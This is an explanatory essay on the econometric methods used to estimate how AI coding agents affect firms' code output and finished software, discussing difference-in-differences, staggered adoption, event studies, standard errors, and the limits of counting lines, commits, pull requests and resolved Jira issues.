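Once a firm has an adoption date, the simplest way to estimate the effect is to compare its output before and after that date. In an invented example, a firm's engineers each add 5,000 lines of code a month before it adopts an agent and 6,900 afterwards, a rise of 38 percent. Some of that rise might have happened without the agent, perhaps because the firm had just started on a big new product. A second firm that hasn't adopted yet can be used to estimate how much. Its engineers go from 4,800 lines to 5,200 over the same months.

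| Lines per worker per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 5,000 | 6,900 | 1,900 |
| Firm that hasn't adopted yet | 4,800 | 5,200 | 400 |
| Difference | 200 | 1,700 | 1,500 |

Subtracting the second firm's change from the adopter's leaves 1,500 lines, or 30 percent of the adopter's starting level. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing the firms only in the later period would give 1,700 lines, which overstates the effect because the adopter was already 200 lines ahead.

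Leaving out the second firm can be seriously misleading. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects that adopted agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Without that comparison, the change would have looked like an effect of the agents. The one large change specific to the agent projects was that pull request descriptions became 77 percent longer.

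Leaving out the earlier period is just as risky. In *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, Arcolano sorted Jellyfish's customers by how many of their engineers regularly used AI tools between November 2025 and January 2026. Companies where at least 75 percent did so shipped up to 56 percent more epics per 100 engineers than companies where fewer than 25 percent did. He concluded that the heavy users "are in fact becoming more productive", but the comparison doesn't include earlier output, so those companies may already have been shipping 56 percent more epics in 2021.

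Difference-in-differences removes any lead that stays constant. It still needs the parallel trends assumption, which in the example means that the adopter would also have gained 400 lines without adopting. If it would have gained 1,000, the true effect would be 900 lines, or 18 percent. Nobody can observe what the adopter would have done, so the evidence for the assumption is always indirect.

### The regression

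With hundreds of firms and 63 months of data, an analyst would normally use a regression to do the subtraction. The simplest one is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for firm i in month t, such as lines of code per worker.
- αᵢ is the firm effect, firm i's usual level.
- λₜ is the month effect, a change that all firms share in month t, such as a quiet December.
- Dᵢₜ is 1 if firm i has adopted by month t and 0 if it hasn't.
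- β is the effect of adoption.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the two-firm example, the firm effects are 5,000 for the adopter and 4,800 for the other firm, and the month effect rises from 0 to 400. The adopter's later output is 5,000 + 400 + β = 6,900, so β is 1,500.

In their earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton ran a regression of this kind with one row per worker per month, a yes-or-no variable for the firm's adoption, and controls for worker and month. Controlling for the worker means comparing each engineer with her own past. If a firm replaced some of its engineers with faster ones in the month it bought Copilot, a regression that controlled for the firm but not the worker would attribute the difference to Copilot. Controlling for the worker mostly avoids this error.

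An analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each firm. Suppose a firm with 900 engineers gains 10 percent and one with 100 engineers gains 40 percent. The average gain per firm is 25 percent, but the average weighted by engineers is 13 percent. The first number is more useful to someone running a typical firm, and the second to someone interested in the whole industry.

### How staggered adoption can break the regression

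The regression works well when all the adopters start in the same month. Adoption in the Jellyfish data was "staggered", meaning that firms started at different times, and the regression's estimate can then be badly wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for two firms that would each produce 100 units of code a month without AI. Firm E adopts early, in month 2, and its gain grows from 10 units to 20 as more engineers start using the tool. Firm L adopts late, in month 3, and gains 10.

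| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm E | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Firm L | 100 | 100 | 110 |

From month 1 to month 2, Firm E rises by 10 and Firm L doesn't change, so the estimated effect is 10, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, Firm L adopts and rises by 10, but Firm E also rises by 10 because its gain is still growing. An analyst who used Firm E as the comparison would subtract 10 from 10 and wrongly conclude that adoption had no effect on Firm L.

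The regression includes that second comparison automatically, because it compares adopting firms with any firm whose adoption status stays the same, even one that adopted earlier. For these six numbers, it averages the two comparisons, 10 and 0, so β is 5. That is lower than every gain in the table (10, 20 and 10, which average 13.3). If Firm E's gain had grown to 40 instead of 20, β would be −5, and the tool would seem to have hurt the firms even though it helped both.

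This could easily matter for agents. Firms' gains probably did grow after adoption, since take-up spreads gradually and the agents themselves got better.

The error can also differ between code and finished software. Suppose adoption raises code by 10 units immediately and permanently, and raises resolved issues by 5 units starting a month later. With the same two firms and three months, the regression correctly estimates 10 for code but gives −2.5 for resolved issues. None of the extra code would appear to have become finished software, when half of it had, a month late. A poorly chosen regression could therefore make a delay look like a bottleneck.

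Adding a third firm that never adopts would help. In the first example, it would raise β from 5 to 10, which is still below the true average of 13.3.

### Cleaner comparisons

Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). He proved that β in the simple regression is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data, including those that use earlier adopters as the comparison group. The weights depend on the size of the groups and on when they adopt, and groups that adopt near the middle of the period tend to count for more. An analyst can use his formula to list the comparisons and see how much of the estimate comes from those that use earlier adopters as the comparison group, but the formula doesn't provide a better estimate.

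Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna provide one in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021). They group firms by adoption month and estimate each group's effect in each later month, comparing it only with firms that haven't adopted yet or never do. The analyst then averages these effects using explicitly chosen weights. If the table had a third firm that stayed at 100 throughout, their method would recover the gains of 10, 20 and 10. Without that firm, it would recover only the first 10, because no comparison firm is left by month 3.

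In *Revisiting Event-Study Designs* (2024), Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess estimate the firm and month effects using only observations from before adoption, then use them to predict what each adopter would have produced without the tool. The effect is actual output minus predicted output. With the third firm in the table, the prediction for Firm E in month 3 is 100, so its gain is 20. This method uses all of a firm's earlier months, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna's usually measures change from the last month before adoption. The extra months make the estimate more precise if trends were parallel all along, but they can bias the estimate if trends were parallel only recently.

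Chen and Stratton describe their design as staggered difference-in-differences, comparing early adopters with "late and non-adopting firms". That description would fit any of these methods or the simple regression. Their earlier post used the simple regression, but it covered only interactive tools, so the paper may use a different method.

### The event-study graph

A single β does not show how the effect changes over time, so economists usually also estimate a separate effect for each month relative to adoption and plot the results. Month 0 is the adoption month, and the estimate for the month before it is normally set to zero. If the effect is real and the trends were parallel, the estimates before adoption should be close to zero and those after it should rise, either in one jump or gradually.

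The graph's rightmost points come only from early adopters. A firm that adopted an agent in April 2025 would have 11 later months of data in the August version and 16 in the November version, while a firm that adopted one in January 2026 would have two and seven. The graph can therefore rise or fall even when no firm's gain changes. If early adopters gain a constant 20 percent and late adopters a constant 10 percent, the graph might start at 15 percent and climb to 20 once the late adopters drop out.

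Staggered adoption can distort the graph too. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) that, in the usual regression, the point for one month can pick up effects from other months when groups of adopters respond differently. The points before adoption might then slope upward even though trends were parallel, or look flat when trends weren't parallel. They propose estimating the path separately for each group of adopters, using firms that never adopt (or the last group to adopt, before it does so) as the comparison, and then averaging the paths, weighted by group size.

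A flat line before adoption is encouraging, but small differences in growth are hard to see. Suppose adopters were already growing one percentage point a month faster than other firms, and each estimate on the graph has a margin of error of five percentage points. Over the four months before adoption, the gap would reach only four points and could pass for noise. If it continued for a year after adoption, it would add 12 points and look like a sizable gain from AI. Using simulations modeled on published economics papers, Jonathan Roth found in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that the usual checks could miss trends large enough to matter, and that publishing only the results that pass can make the bias worse.

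An analyst can also calculate how large a difference in trends would be needed to explain the result. In the invented case above, a gap of one point a month could explain most of a 12 percent gain after a year, but less than half of a 30 percent gain. The line can also rise before month 0 if adoption dates are recorded late, so such a rise alone doesn't prove that adopters were already growing faster.

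### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Even a perfect design gives a slightly different estimate for each sample of firms. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the intervals are constructed correctly, 95 percent of them will contain the true effect over repeated samples. If the interval includes zero, the estimate isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

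These intervals determine which effect sizes a study can rule out. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that adopting agents had a small, positive and statistically insignificant effect on finished software, and they ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent of the baseline mean. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a 12 percent increase, which many managers would welcome.

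Woodruff reports a November estimate of 13.7 percent for resolved issues, which is above the range in the August version. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the August interval accounts only for chance variation in data that end in March 2026, not for better agents, wider take-up or a different set of firms. For the same reason, the 12 percent in the August version is not a ceiling on what agents can do for a company.

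If the estimate just reaches significance at the 5 percent level, its standard error is about 7 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 27 percent. If it just reaches the 10 percent level, the interval is about −3 to 30 percent. In both cases, the data are consistent with anything from almost no gain in finished software to a gain of more than a quarter.

A significant increase in code and an insignificant increase in issues do not by themselves show that the two effects differ. If code rose by 30 percent with a standard error of 10 points (invented figures), its interval would run from about 10 to 50 percent and overlap with an interval for issues that ends at 12 percent. The better test estimates the difference between the two effects directly, with its own interval. Because both effects are estimated from the same firms, some of the chance variation cancels out, so the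 difference can be clear even when the separate intervals overlap.

The standard error depends on which observations the analyst treats as independent. The August version has about 1,000 workers per firm, but a single decision by the firm gives them all the agent, and a bad quarter affects many of them at once. Under a standard formula, grouping multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of workers per firm and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' output. With m = 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 11 times as large, and the standard error 3.3 times as large, as they would be if workers' output were uncorrelated.

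A firm's productivity in one month also tends to be related to its productivity in the next. Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan showed how much this matters in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004). They randomly assigned imaginary laws to American states and estimated the laws' effects on women's wages. Methods that ignored the link between years produced significant effects for up to 45 percent of the laws, when the correct rate was 5 percent. The usual solution is to cluster standard errors by the unit that makes the adoption decision, which here is the firm. The study therefore has at most several hundred independent observations, even though it has hundreds of millions of work events.

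### The procurement argument

Chen and Stratton defend the parallel trends assumption by describing how companies buy software. Before a firm adopts an AI tool, it gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton call this variation "plausibly orthogonal to firms' growth trajectories", meaning unrelated to how fast the firms would have grown anyway.

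Suppose two similar firms decide in January 2025 to buy Cursor. One firm's lawyer approves the contract in two weeks. The other firm's lawyer is on leave, and its security team then asks where its code would be sent, so approval takes until August. For about six months, the second firm is a good comparison for the first because the delay has nothing to do with its engineers.

The argument is much weaker as an explanation of why the firms wanted Cursor in January. A firm may start looking for AI tools because it has just raised money and plans to grow, or because it is in trouble and needs to cut costs. Approval time gives no information about either reason. It also can't explain why some firms never began the process, so the argument supports comparing early adopters with late ones better than comparing adopters with non-adopters. Estimating the effect with and without the firms that never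 adopt would show how much the estimate depends on them.

Approval times aren't entirely random, either. A bank probably takes longer than a games studio to approve a tool that reads its code, and it probably releases software more cautiously too. That difference biases the estimate only if it changes over time, for example because banking and games were growing at different rates. Comparing firms only within the same industry would remove part of this bias.

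A firm whose pilot goes well will probably roll the tool out faster, so the early adopters may be those that benefit most. This doesn't violate the parallel trends assumption, which concerns only what would have happened without AI. But the estimate describes only the firms that adopted, so a firm still hesitating can't assume it would gain as much.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, uses a similar approach with 5,425 firms. Its variation in adoption dates comes from the timing of software sales cycles, which is easier to check than a general account of approval delays. If Chen and Stratton had the date each firm first requested a tool, they could separate the approval delay from the decision to start and use only the delay.

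### Larger firms adopted earlier

Reportedly, the larger firms in the study adopted earlier and the analysis adjusts for size. Earlier adoption by larger firms would fit the findings of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 percent of all firms used AI in at least one part of their business, compared with 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

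Large firms reportedly adopted earlier, which doesn't fit well with the procurement argument. They tend to have more lawyers, more security rules and more people who must sign off, so they should have adopted later if approval delays mainly determined the timing. Their earlier adoption suggests that when a firm began looking mattered at least as much as how long approval took, and the procurement argument does little to explain when firms began looking.

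The firm effect αᵢ removes fixed differences in size, but size can still bias the estimate when firms grow. Suppose a large firm resolves 1,000 issues a month and a small one resolves 100, and both would grow by 10 percent without AI. Only the large firm adopts an agent, and the agent has no effect. The large firm's monthly total rises by 100 issues and the small firm's by 10, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 90 issues, or 9 percent of the large firm's starting level.

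Comparing percentage changes, or output per worker, would avoid this error. Chen and Stratton state their bound on finished software as a share of the baseline mean, which suggests that they estimate effects in units and then convert them to percentages. If so, it matters whether those units are totals or amounts per worker.

It is better to adjust for firm size by giving each size group its own month effects than by adding size to the regression. A firm with 2,000 engineers is then compared with other large firms, so a bad year for large technology companies doesn't distort the estimate. Adding each firm's starting size would achieve nothing, because the firm effect already absorbs anything that doesn't change. Adding its current headcount is risky, because AI might change the headcount, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect.

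Another option is to match each adopter with similar firms before comparing them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses a matched event study. Matching and adjusting both help only with characteristics in the data. Good management, for example, probably makes a firm adopt early and grow quickly, but Jellyfish's records don't measure it.

### Other changes at the time of adoption

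Parallel trends can hold for years and then fail in the month of adoption. A new chief technology officer might buy an agent, reorganize the teams and set tougher targets in the same quarter. The estimates before adoption would still be flat, but the jump afterwards would combine the effects of all three changes.

The chief technology officer of one business software company set a goal of doubling productivity a month before its records of Claude Code use begin, so an estimate for this company would measure the effects of the agent and the goal together. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of code review at a large multinational, cites what is apparently the same company. There, the order to double output with AI brought an equal increase in code to review, and AI review largely replaced human review.

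An order like that should raise output as soon as the email goes out, before anybody uses the agent, and should raise it even among engineers who never use it. Commit times might also show more work in the evenings and at weekends. None of this would be conclusive, because an agent can change the work of colleagues who don't use it. Still, a large jump in output among non-users in the month of the email would be hard to attribute to Claude Code.

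A reorganization would appear in the HR records as many people changing teams at once. If it also introduced a rule requiring small pull requests, the number of pull requests would jump while lines of code barely changed. An analyst could drop every firm where, say, at least a fifth of the engineers changed teams within three months of adoption, and see whether the estimates change.

Hiring can raise total commits while lowering commits per engineer. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who each make 20 commits a month, and it hires 20 more who each make 10 while they learn the code. Total commits rise by 10 percent, and commits per engineer fall by 8 percent. If the firm adopted an agent that month, the agent would look helpful by total commits and harmful by commits per engineer. Following only the engineers who were there before and after adoption would mostly solve this, although they might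 also slow down for a while to train the new hires.

Firms that already had assistants also adopted agents. If a firm's engineers were still getting better with Copilot when it adopted an agent, the agent's estimated effect would include the rest of that improvement. On an event-study graph, output would rise steadily before the firm adopted the agent and keep rising at the same rate afterwards. The best comparison is a firm that has had Copilot for about as long but has no agent. Including both adoption variables in one regression may not separate the two effects. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille showed in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Difference-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (2023) that the estimate for one treatment can then include effects of the other.

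Firms that went straight from no AI to an agent need a separate estimate, since their gain includes whatever an assistant would have added.

### Running out of firms to compare

Cleaner methods require firms that haven't adopted coding agents, and these were becoming scarcer. The November version uses data through August 2026, when there were presumably even fewer such firms than in March.

The estimates for recent months are less precise because fewer comparison firms remain. If 640 firms had no agent in early 2025 and only 40 still had none by August 2026, the chance variation in the comparison group's average would be about four times as large, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of firms. The confidence intervals on an event-study graph should therefore widen. Once the last firm adopts, these methods can't estimate an effect for later months.

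The remaining firms may also be unusual. By the summer of 2026, a software company without a coding agent might be a defense contractor with strict security rules, a business that is winding down, or a firm whose engineers use an agent that Jellyfish doesn't track. If output at these firms fell by 10 percent because several were in trouble, the estimated effect of agents would rise by roughly 10 percentage points, for resolved issues as well as for lines of code. The November estimates are higher than the August ones for both measures, as one would expect if the comparison group were weakening, but more capable agents could also explain the increase.

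Two checks would help tell these explanations apart. The first is to rerun the November analysis on the same firms but stop in March 2026. If the estimates fall toward the August ones, the extra months account for the rise. The second is to compare early adopters only with firms that adopted within the following year, leaving out those that never adopted. If the effect remained, little of it would be due to comparisons with firms that adopted much later or never.

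## Measuring code output by lines, commits and pull requests

Chen and Stratton compare firms' coding activity by lines of code added, commits and pull requests, which they call common measures of coding output. Counting these doesn't require judging how good the code is or how hard it was to write.

Counts of lines, commits and pull requests are all easy to inflate. A firm's fixed habits, such as committing every hour, don't bias the estimates, because difference-in-differences removes constant differences between firms. A change in habits in the month of adoption does bias them, and agents can easily cause one, since they write code in their own style and often make their own commits.

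### What each measure counts

Of the three measures, lines of code added comes closest to measuring the quantity of text. Git treats an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so reformatting an old file can add thousands of lines without changing what the program does. Deletions don't count, so an engineer who removes 2,000 obsolete lines and writes 50 new ones gets credit for 50, even though she may have been very productive. Programs also generate some files, such as long lists of the outside packages that a product uses.

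A commit can contain one corrected comma or a week's work. The number of commits also depends on where the analyst counts them. Some teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, so a count on the main branch would show one commit where the engineer made four. The August data contain roughly four commits for each pull request.

Chen and Stratton count every pull request submitted, even if the reviewer rejects it. This is the most useful of the three measures for studying a bottleneck in review, because each pull request is a new item for somebody to read. However, a company can quickly inflate the count by telling engineers to submit smaller changes.

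The best reason for using all three measures is that they have different weaknesses. A huge generated file adds many lines but perhaps only one commit and one pull request. Committing more often raises only the number of commits. If only one measure rose after adoption, a change in habits would be the obvious explanation. A rise in all three is harder to dismiss, though the measures aren't independent evidence, since the same agent can write longer code, commit it more often and open more pull requests.

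### The estimates

| Increase after adoption | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% | 44% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% | – |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% | 35.7% |

For assistants, the estimated increase is 12 percent for lines and 9 percent for commits, but only the increase in commits is statistically significant. The estimate for lines must therefore be noisier. If significance is judged at the usual 5 percent level, its standard error is at least 6 percentage points, compared with less than 4.6 for commits.

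A single file can greatly change a firm's line count. Suppose a firm's 50 engineers add 250,000 lines in a normal month. If one of them commits a 50,000-line generated file, the firm's total rises by 20 percent, but its number of commits rises by only one. Analysts can reduce this distortion by capping extreme values before estimating the effect.

All three August estimates for agents are statistically significant but could be imprecise. The confidence interval for lines could run from just above zero to almost 60 percent.

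The 30 percent increase is reportedly about 1,494 extra lines per worker per month, on a baseline mean of 5,017. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, gives a rounded figure of 1,500. Assuming 21 working days in a month, the average worker goes from about 239 lines a day to 310. Even 239 lines is a lot to type and check every day, so the baseline probably includes some generated or copied files.

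These figures are per worker, but the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes the 30 percent as an increase in total lines. Per-worker and total increases would differ if adopting firms also hired or lost engineers. The average also includes people who never use the agent, which lowers it, and Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains among individual developers on GitHub.

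### Why the November estimates are higher

Woodruff reports the November increases in lines and pull requests but not the one in commits. If commits had kept the same proportion to pull requests as in August, they would have risen by about 31 percent, but that is only a guess.

The November version has five more months of data and a different set of firms. During those months, agents also became more capable and people used them more. Woodruff doesn't mention any attempt to separate these explanations, but some arithmetic helps show how much each would have to contribute.

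If the extra months explain the whole rise, the effect in those months must have been well above 44 percent, because the overall estimate also includes the earlier months. If the effect up to March 2026 was 30 percent and the new months make up half of the observations after adoption, the effect in the new months would have to average 58 percent. If they make up only a third, it would have to average 72 percent. So the November estimate may substantially understate what agents were adding by the summer of 2026.

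Better agents could produce an increase like that. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks people gave Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. An agent that can finish a longer task will usually write more code per request. However, some of those users may just have become more willing to assign long tasks to an agent that could already do them.

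There is also good evidence of wider use. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Much of that increase probably came during the five extra months in the November version. But the figures cover all of GitHub and don't show whether more firms adopted agents or more engineers used them at firms that already had them. Only more users at existing adopters would directly raise the estimated effect per adopting firm. Many new adopters with few users each would lower it.

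Following engineers who were already using an agent in January 2026 could help separate the effect of better agents from that of wider use. Growth in their output after that month couldn't come from new users, although it could come from the same people using the agent more often.

The change in the set of firms is probably a smaller part of the explanation. Suppose 300 of the 718 firms had adopted agents, with an average gain of 30 percent, and all 63 missing firms were adopters that had gained nothing. Dropping those 63 would raise the average to only 38 percent. This is a rough check, and the effect could be larger if many other firms also entered or left, or if the comparison group changed.

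The ratio of lines to pull requests barely changed between the two versions. In the August version, lines rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, which implies about 6 percent more lines per pull request (1.30 ÷ 1.23 = 1.06). The November figures give the same result. If agents had merely become wordier, this percentage would have grown.

### How agents can inflate the counts

If the engineer with the PDF button would have written 100 lines by hand, an agent might write 130, with longer comments, checks for errors that can't occur, and boilerplate (routine code that takes little thought). The line count is 30 percent higher, but the customer gets the same button. Some of the extra lines may be useful, such as a test that catches the problem with foreign-currency invoices and saves the reviewer work.

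On GitHub, lines of code can grow much more than the other measures. According to IT Brew, researchers from MIT and Wharton found that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent and pull requests by 65 percent. That is about five times as many lines per pull request, so a study that counted only lines would show a much larger increase than one that counted only pull requests.

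Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, a post on his software blog, argues that counting lines sometimes makes sense with coding agents, because there used to be a hard limit on how much an engineer could produce. This is a reasonable argument for an engineer who knows that her own standards haven't slipped, but nobody can tell from a line count whether standards have slipped across several hundred firms.

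Commits are even easier to multiply. An agent can commit after every small step, while a person might wait until the whole function runs. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that "people could make a huge number of commits quickly", according to Pipeline Mag, which quotes the August version. Still, the August estimates don't look like the same code split into smaller commits. They imply about 8 percent more lines per commit, whereas 20 percent more commits with no extra code would mean 17 percent fewer.

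Agents can also lead people to split work into more pull requests. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. If our engineer gives one agent the invoice layout, another the button and a third the tests, she may end up with three pull requests instead of one.

Repairs also add to the number of pull requests. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects, and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests as for people's. Agents wrote every commit in 76.4 percent of the pull requests that made these fixes. If an agent gets a feature wrong and then repairs it, the feature can therefore count as two pull requests by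 the agent.

These repairs probably have a modest effect on the total. If 10 in every 100 human pull requests later needed a fix, odds 1.62 times as high would mean about 15 in every 100 for agents. If agents wrote all of a firm's code and each faulty pull request took one fix, the firm would have only about five extra pull requests per 100. That is far below the 23 percent increase in the August version, though companies' private code may need more or fewer repairs than open-source projects do.

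### Testing for split pull requests

If firms were only splitting the same work into more pull requests, the pull requests should have become smaller. The table shows what would happen if a firm that used to open 100 pull requests a month, with 100 lines each, opened 23 percent more.

| | Pull requests | Total lines | Lines per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
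| Same code, split more finely | 123 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 30 percent more code | 123 | 13,000 | 106 |

According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found no significant change in pull-request size. The 19 percent fall in the second row would fit that finding only if the estimate were very imprecise. The third row fits much better and also matches the rise in total lines. So splitting alone is a poor explanation for the increase in pull requests.

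The finding can be consistent with earlier research by Jellyfish, which found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18 percent more code on average, because a firm's average includes pull requests written without AI. If a third of a firm's pull requests were AI-assisted and 18 percent larger, the average would rise by only 6 percent, which could easily be too small to distinguish from chance. Engineers may also choose AI for bigger jobs, in which case the tool didn't cause the whole 18 percent difference.

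An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. A firm might start opening many tiny pull requests and a few enormous ones without changing the mean size. The median would fall, because the few enormous pull requests barely affect it.

Padding and splitting are harder to detect when they happen together. Suppose an agent writes 13,000 lines to do what used to take 10,000, and engineers divide them among 123 pull requests instead of 100. The average pull request is 106 lines, the same as in the last row of the table, but the firm has built nothing more. Pull-request size can't distinguish this case from real growth. Matching pull requests to Jira issues would help by showing whether a job like the PDF button, which used to take one pull request, now takes two.

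## Measuring finished software by resolved issues and epics

More pull requests help a firm only if they lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton measure finished software by counting the Jira issues a firm's workers resolve and the epics they complete, not releases.

Chen and Stratton's results are about entries in a tracking system, but press reports often described them as if they were about software releases. In October, Slashdot summed up the study by saying that agents increase the amount of code but not the amount of software that companies "actually ship". Jellyfish had earlier written of "features shipped". A release is a new version of a product, and it can contain anywhere from one resolved issue to hundreds. Demirer and colleagues do count releases.

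### What a resolved issue shows

Resolved issues accurately measure deployed code for a team that never closes an issue before deployment. If such a team resolves ten issues in March, its customers receive ten changes that month.

Other teams close an issue as soon as a colleague approves the code. If they release once a month, their dates are a few weeks early, which hardly matters over five years of data. Issues that never lead to a deployment are a bigger problem. Somebody may close an issue because it duplicates another or has sat untouched for two years. Suppose a firm that normally resolves 600 issues a month also closes 150 old requests just before it starts using an agent. Its resolved issues rise by 25 percent around the time of adoption, although it has built nothing extra. Jira lets teams record why they closed an issue, so an analyst could exclude these cases wherever the teams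 filled in the reason.

Customers may not be able to use the change even after it is deployed. Companies often deploy a new feature switched off, then turn it on for a few customers at a time. The PDF button could be in production for months, with its issue resolved, before any customer sees it.

Some issues involve no product code. The twelve categories in Chen and Stratton's earlier post for Jellyfish include documentation, project management and administrative work. Epics aren't always features either. The software company Red Hat has an epic in its own tracker called *Jira AI enhancements implemented*, with the resolution "Done". Its goal was to improve Jira with AI so that teams would spend 15 percent less time refining new features by the end of 2025. This is a change to how Red Hat works rather than a feature for its customers.

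Deployment records would allow a direct check, and at least some Jellyfish customers have them. In a Jellyfish press release, an engineering manager at TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, reported that deployments and resolved epics had both doubled after the company adopted an AI coding tool. Chen and Stratton's approach requires the two measures to move together in this way, but one customer's report in a press release is weak evidence. Comparing the measures at every firm that has both would be much more convincing.

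### Changes in how teams divide their work

A count of issues also depends on how big each one is. If a team used to divide "let customers handle their own billing" into nine issues and now divides it into twelve, its count rises by a third even though customers get the same software.

Agents give teams a reason to do this. Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, says one of its teams relied on good tickets (issues) to define agents' tasks. It is also working on a way for agents to record technical debt (shortcuts in the code that someone will have to fix later) as soon as they find it. If each finding became a separate issue and an agent fixed it the same afternoon, the number of resolved issues could rise quickly without customers noticing any difference.

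The count of resolved issues can also understate what an engineer did. With an agent, she might treat the PDF button, a spreadsheet button and automatic invoice emails as one issue, because the whole job now takes her a day.

Counting epics avoids much of this problem, since dividing an epic into more issues doesn't create more epics. But epics are rarer, so the count is noisier. At nine issues per epic, a firm that resolves 120 issues a month completes about 13 epics, and two more would raise the count by 15 percent.

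Epics also take longer to finish than issues. Suppose an epic needs six months of work, and the firm adopts an agent after four. If the agent lets the team work 20 percent faster, the team finishes the epic only about ten days early. For a firm that adopted an agent in early 2026, most epics in the August data would have begun before then.

Neither count measures value to customers. Jellyfish suggested that cautious companies may be using AI on bug backlogs and maintenance rather than on important features. Such a company could resolve many more issues without increasing its sales.

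### The August and November estimates

The table lists the results for finished software and the related checks on issue size, bugs and employment. A dash marks a result missing from the introduction to the August version or from Woodruff's account of the November version.

| Effect of adoption | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved issues, agents | small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out | 13.7% rise, borderline |
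| Resolved issues, assistants | small rise, not significant | about zero |
| Resolved epics, agents | small rise, not significant | – |
| Resolved epics, assistants | small rise, not significant | – |
| Predicted length of an issue | no change found | – |
| Bug reports per developer | – | no significant change |
| Total employment, agents | fall of more than 2.9% ruled out | – |
| Engineering employment, agents | fall of more than 13.8% ruled out | – |

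The August estimate for agents is reportedly about 0.12 more resolved issues per worker per month, or one extra issue per worker about every eight months.

If the confidence interval runs from below zero to the 12 percent limit, the estimate in the middle, 0.12 more issues a month, must be a gain of less than 6 percent. The average worker's baseline would then be more than two issues a month. This fits the August data, which contain about 94 issues per worker. If the average worker was in the data for two years, that is about four issues a month, and 0.12 more is a gain of 3 percent.

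A gain of 3 percent would be disappointing for a tool that raised lines of code by 30 percent. But the data were also consistent with a gain of, say, 11 percent, which at a firm with 200 engineers would be like adding 22 more. Readers of Slashdot's headline, "AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software", could easily miss that a statistically insignificant gain could still be valuable.

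The November estimate of 13.7 percent is much larger but only borderline significant, with an interval from around zero to nearly 30 percent. For a worker who used to resolve four issues a month, the best estimate is about half an issue more per month, but the true gain could easily be anywhere from zero to one.

The November estimate seems less precise than the August one, even though it uses more data. The August figures imply a standard error of between 3 and 6 percentage points, while a November result of 13.7 percent with borderline statistical significance implies 7 or 8. This may be because few comparison firms were left by the summer of 2026. Agents may also help some firms a lot and others very little, which would make the average effect harder to estimate precisely.

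According to Woodruff, the November version found that assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues. This is less puzzling than the result for agents. Assistants had only a small effect on code in August, so there was little extra code to turn into finished software.

### How much of the code gain passed through

Dividing the gain in resolved issues by the gain in code gives a rough estimate of pass-through. The ratios below are calculated from the published percentages for agents and do not appear in the paper.

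| Measure of code | August: 12% limit ÷ code gain | November: 13.7% estimate ÷ code gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 | 13.7 ÷ 44 = 0.31 |
| Pull requests | 12 ÷ 23 = 0.52 | 13.7 ÷ 35.7 = 0.38 |
| Commits | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | – |

At most two-fifths of the August gain in lines of code appeared in resolved issues, compared with a little under a third of the November gain. The November estimate for issues is above August's 12 percent limit, but this doesn't imply that an unusually large share of the code gain reached resolved issues, because the code gain grew too.

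The August pass-through figure of 0.40 is an upper limit and the November figure of 0.31 is a best estimate, so the two do not show that pass-through fell. If resolved issues rose by 3 percent in August, the best estimate of pass-through roughly tripled, from 0.10 to 0.31.

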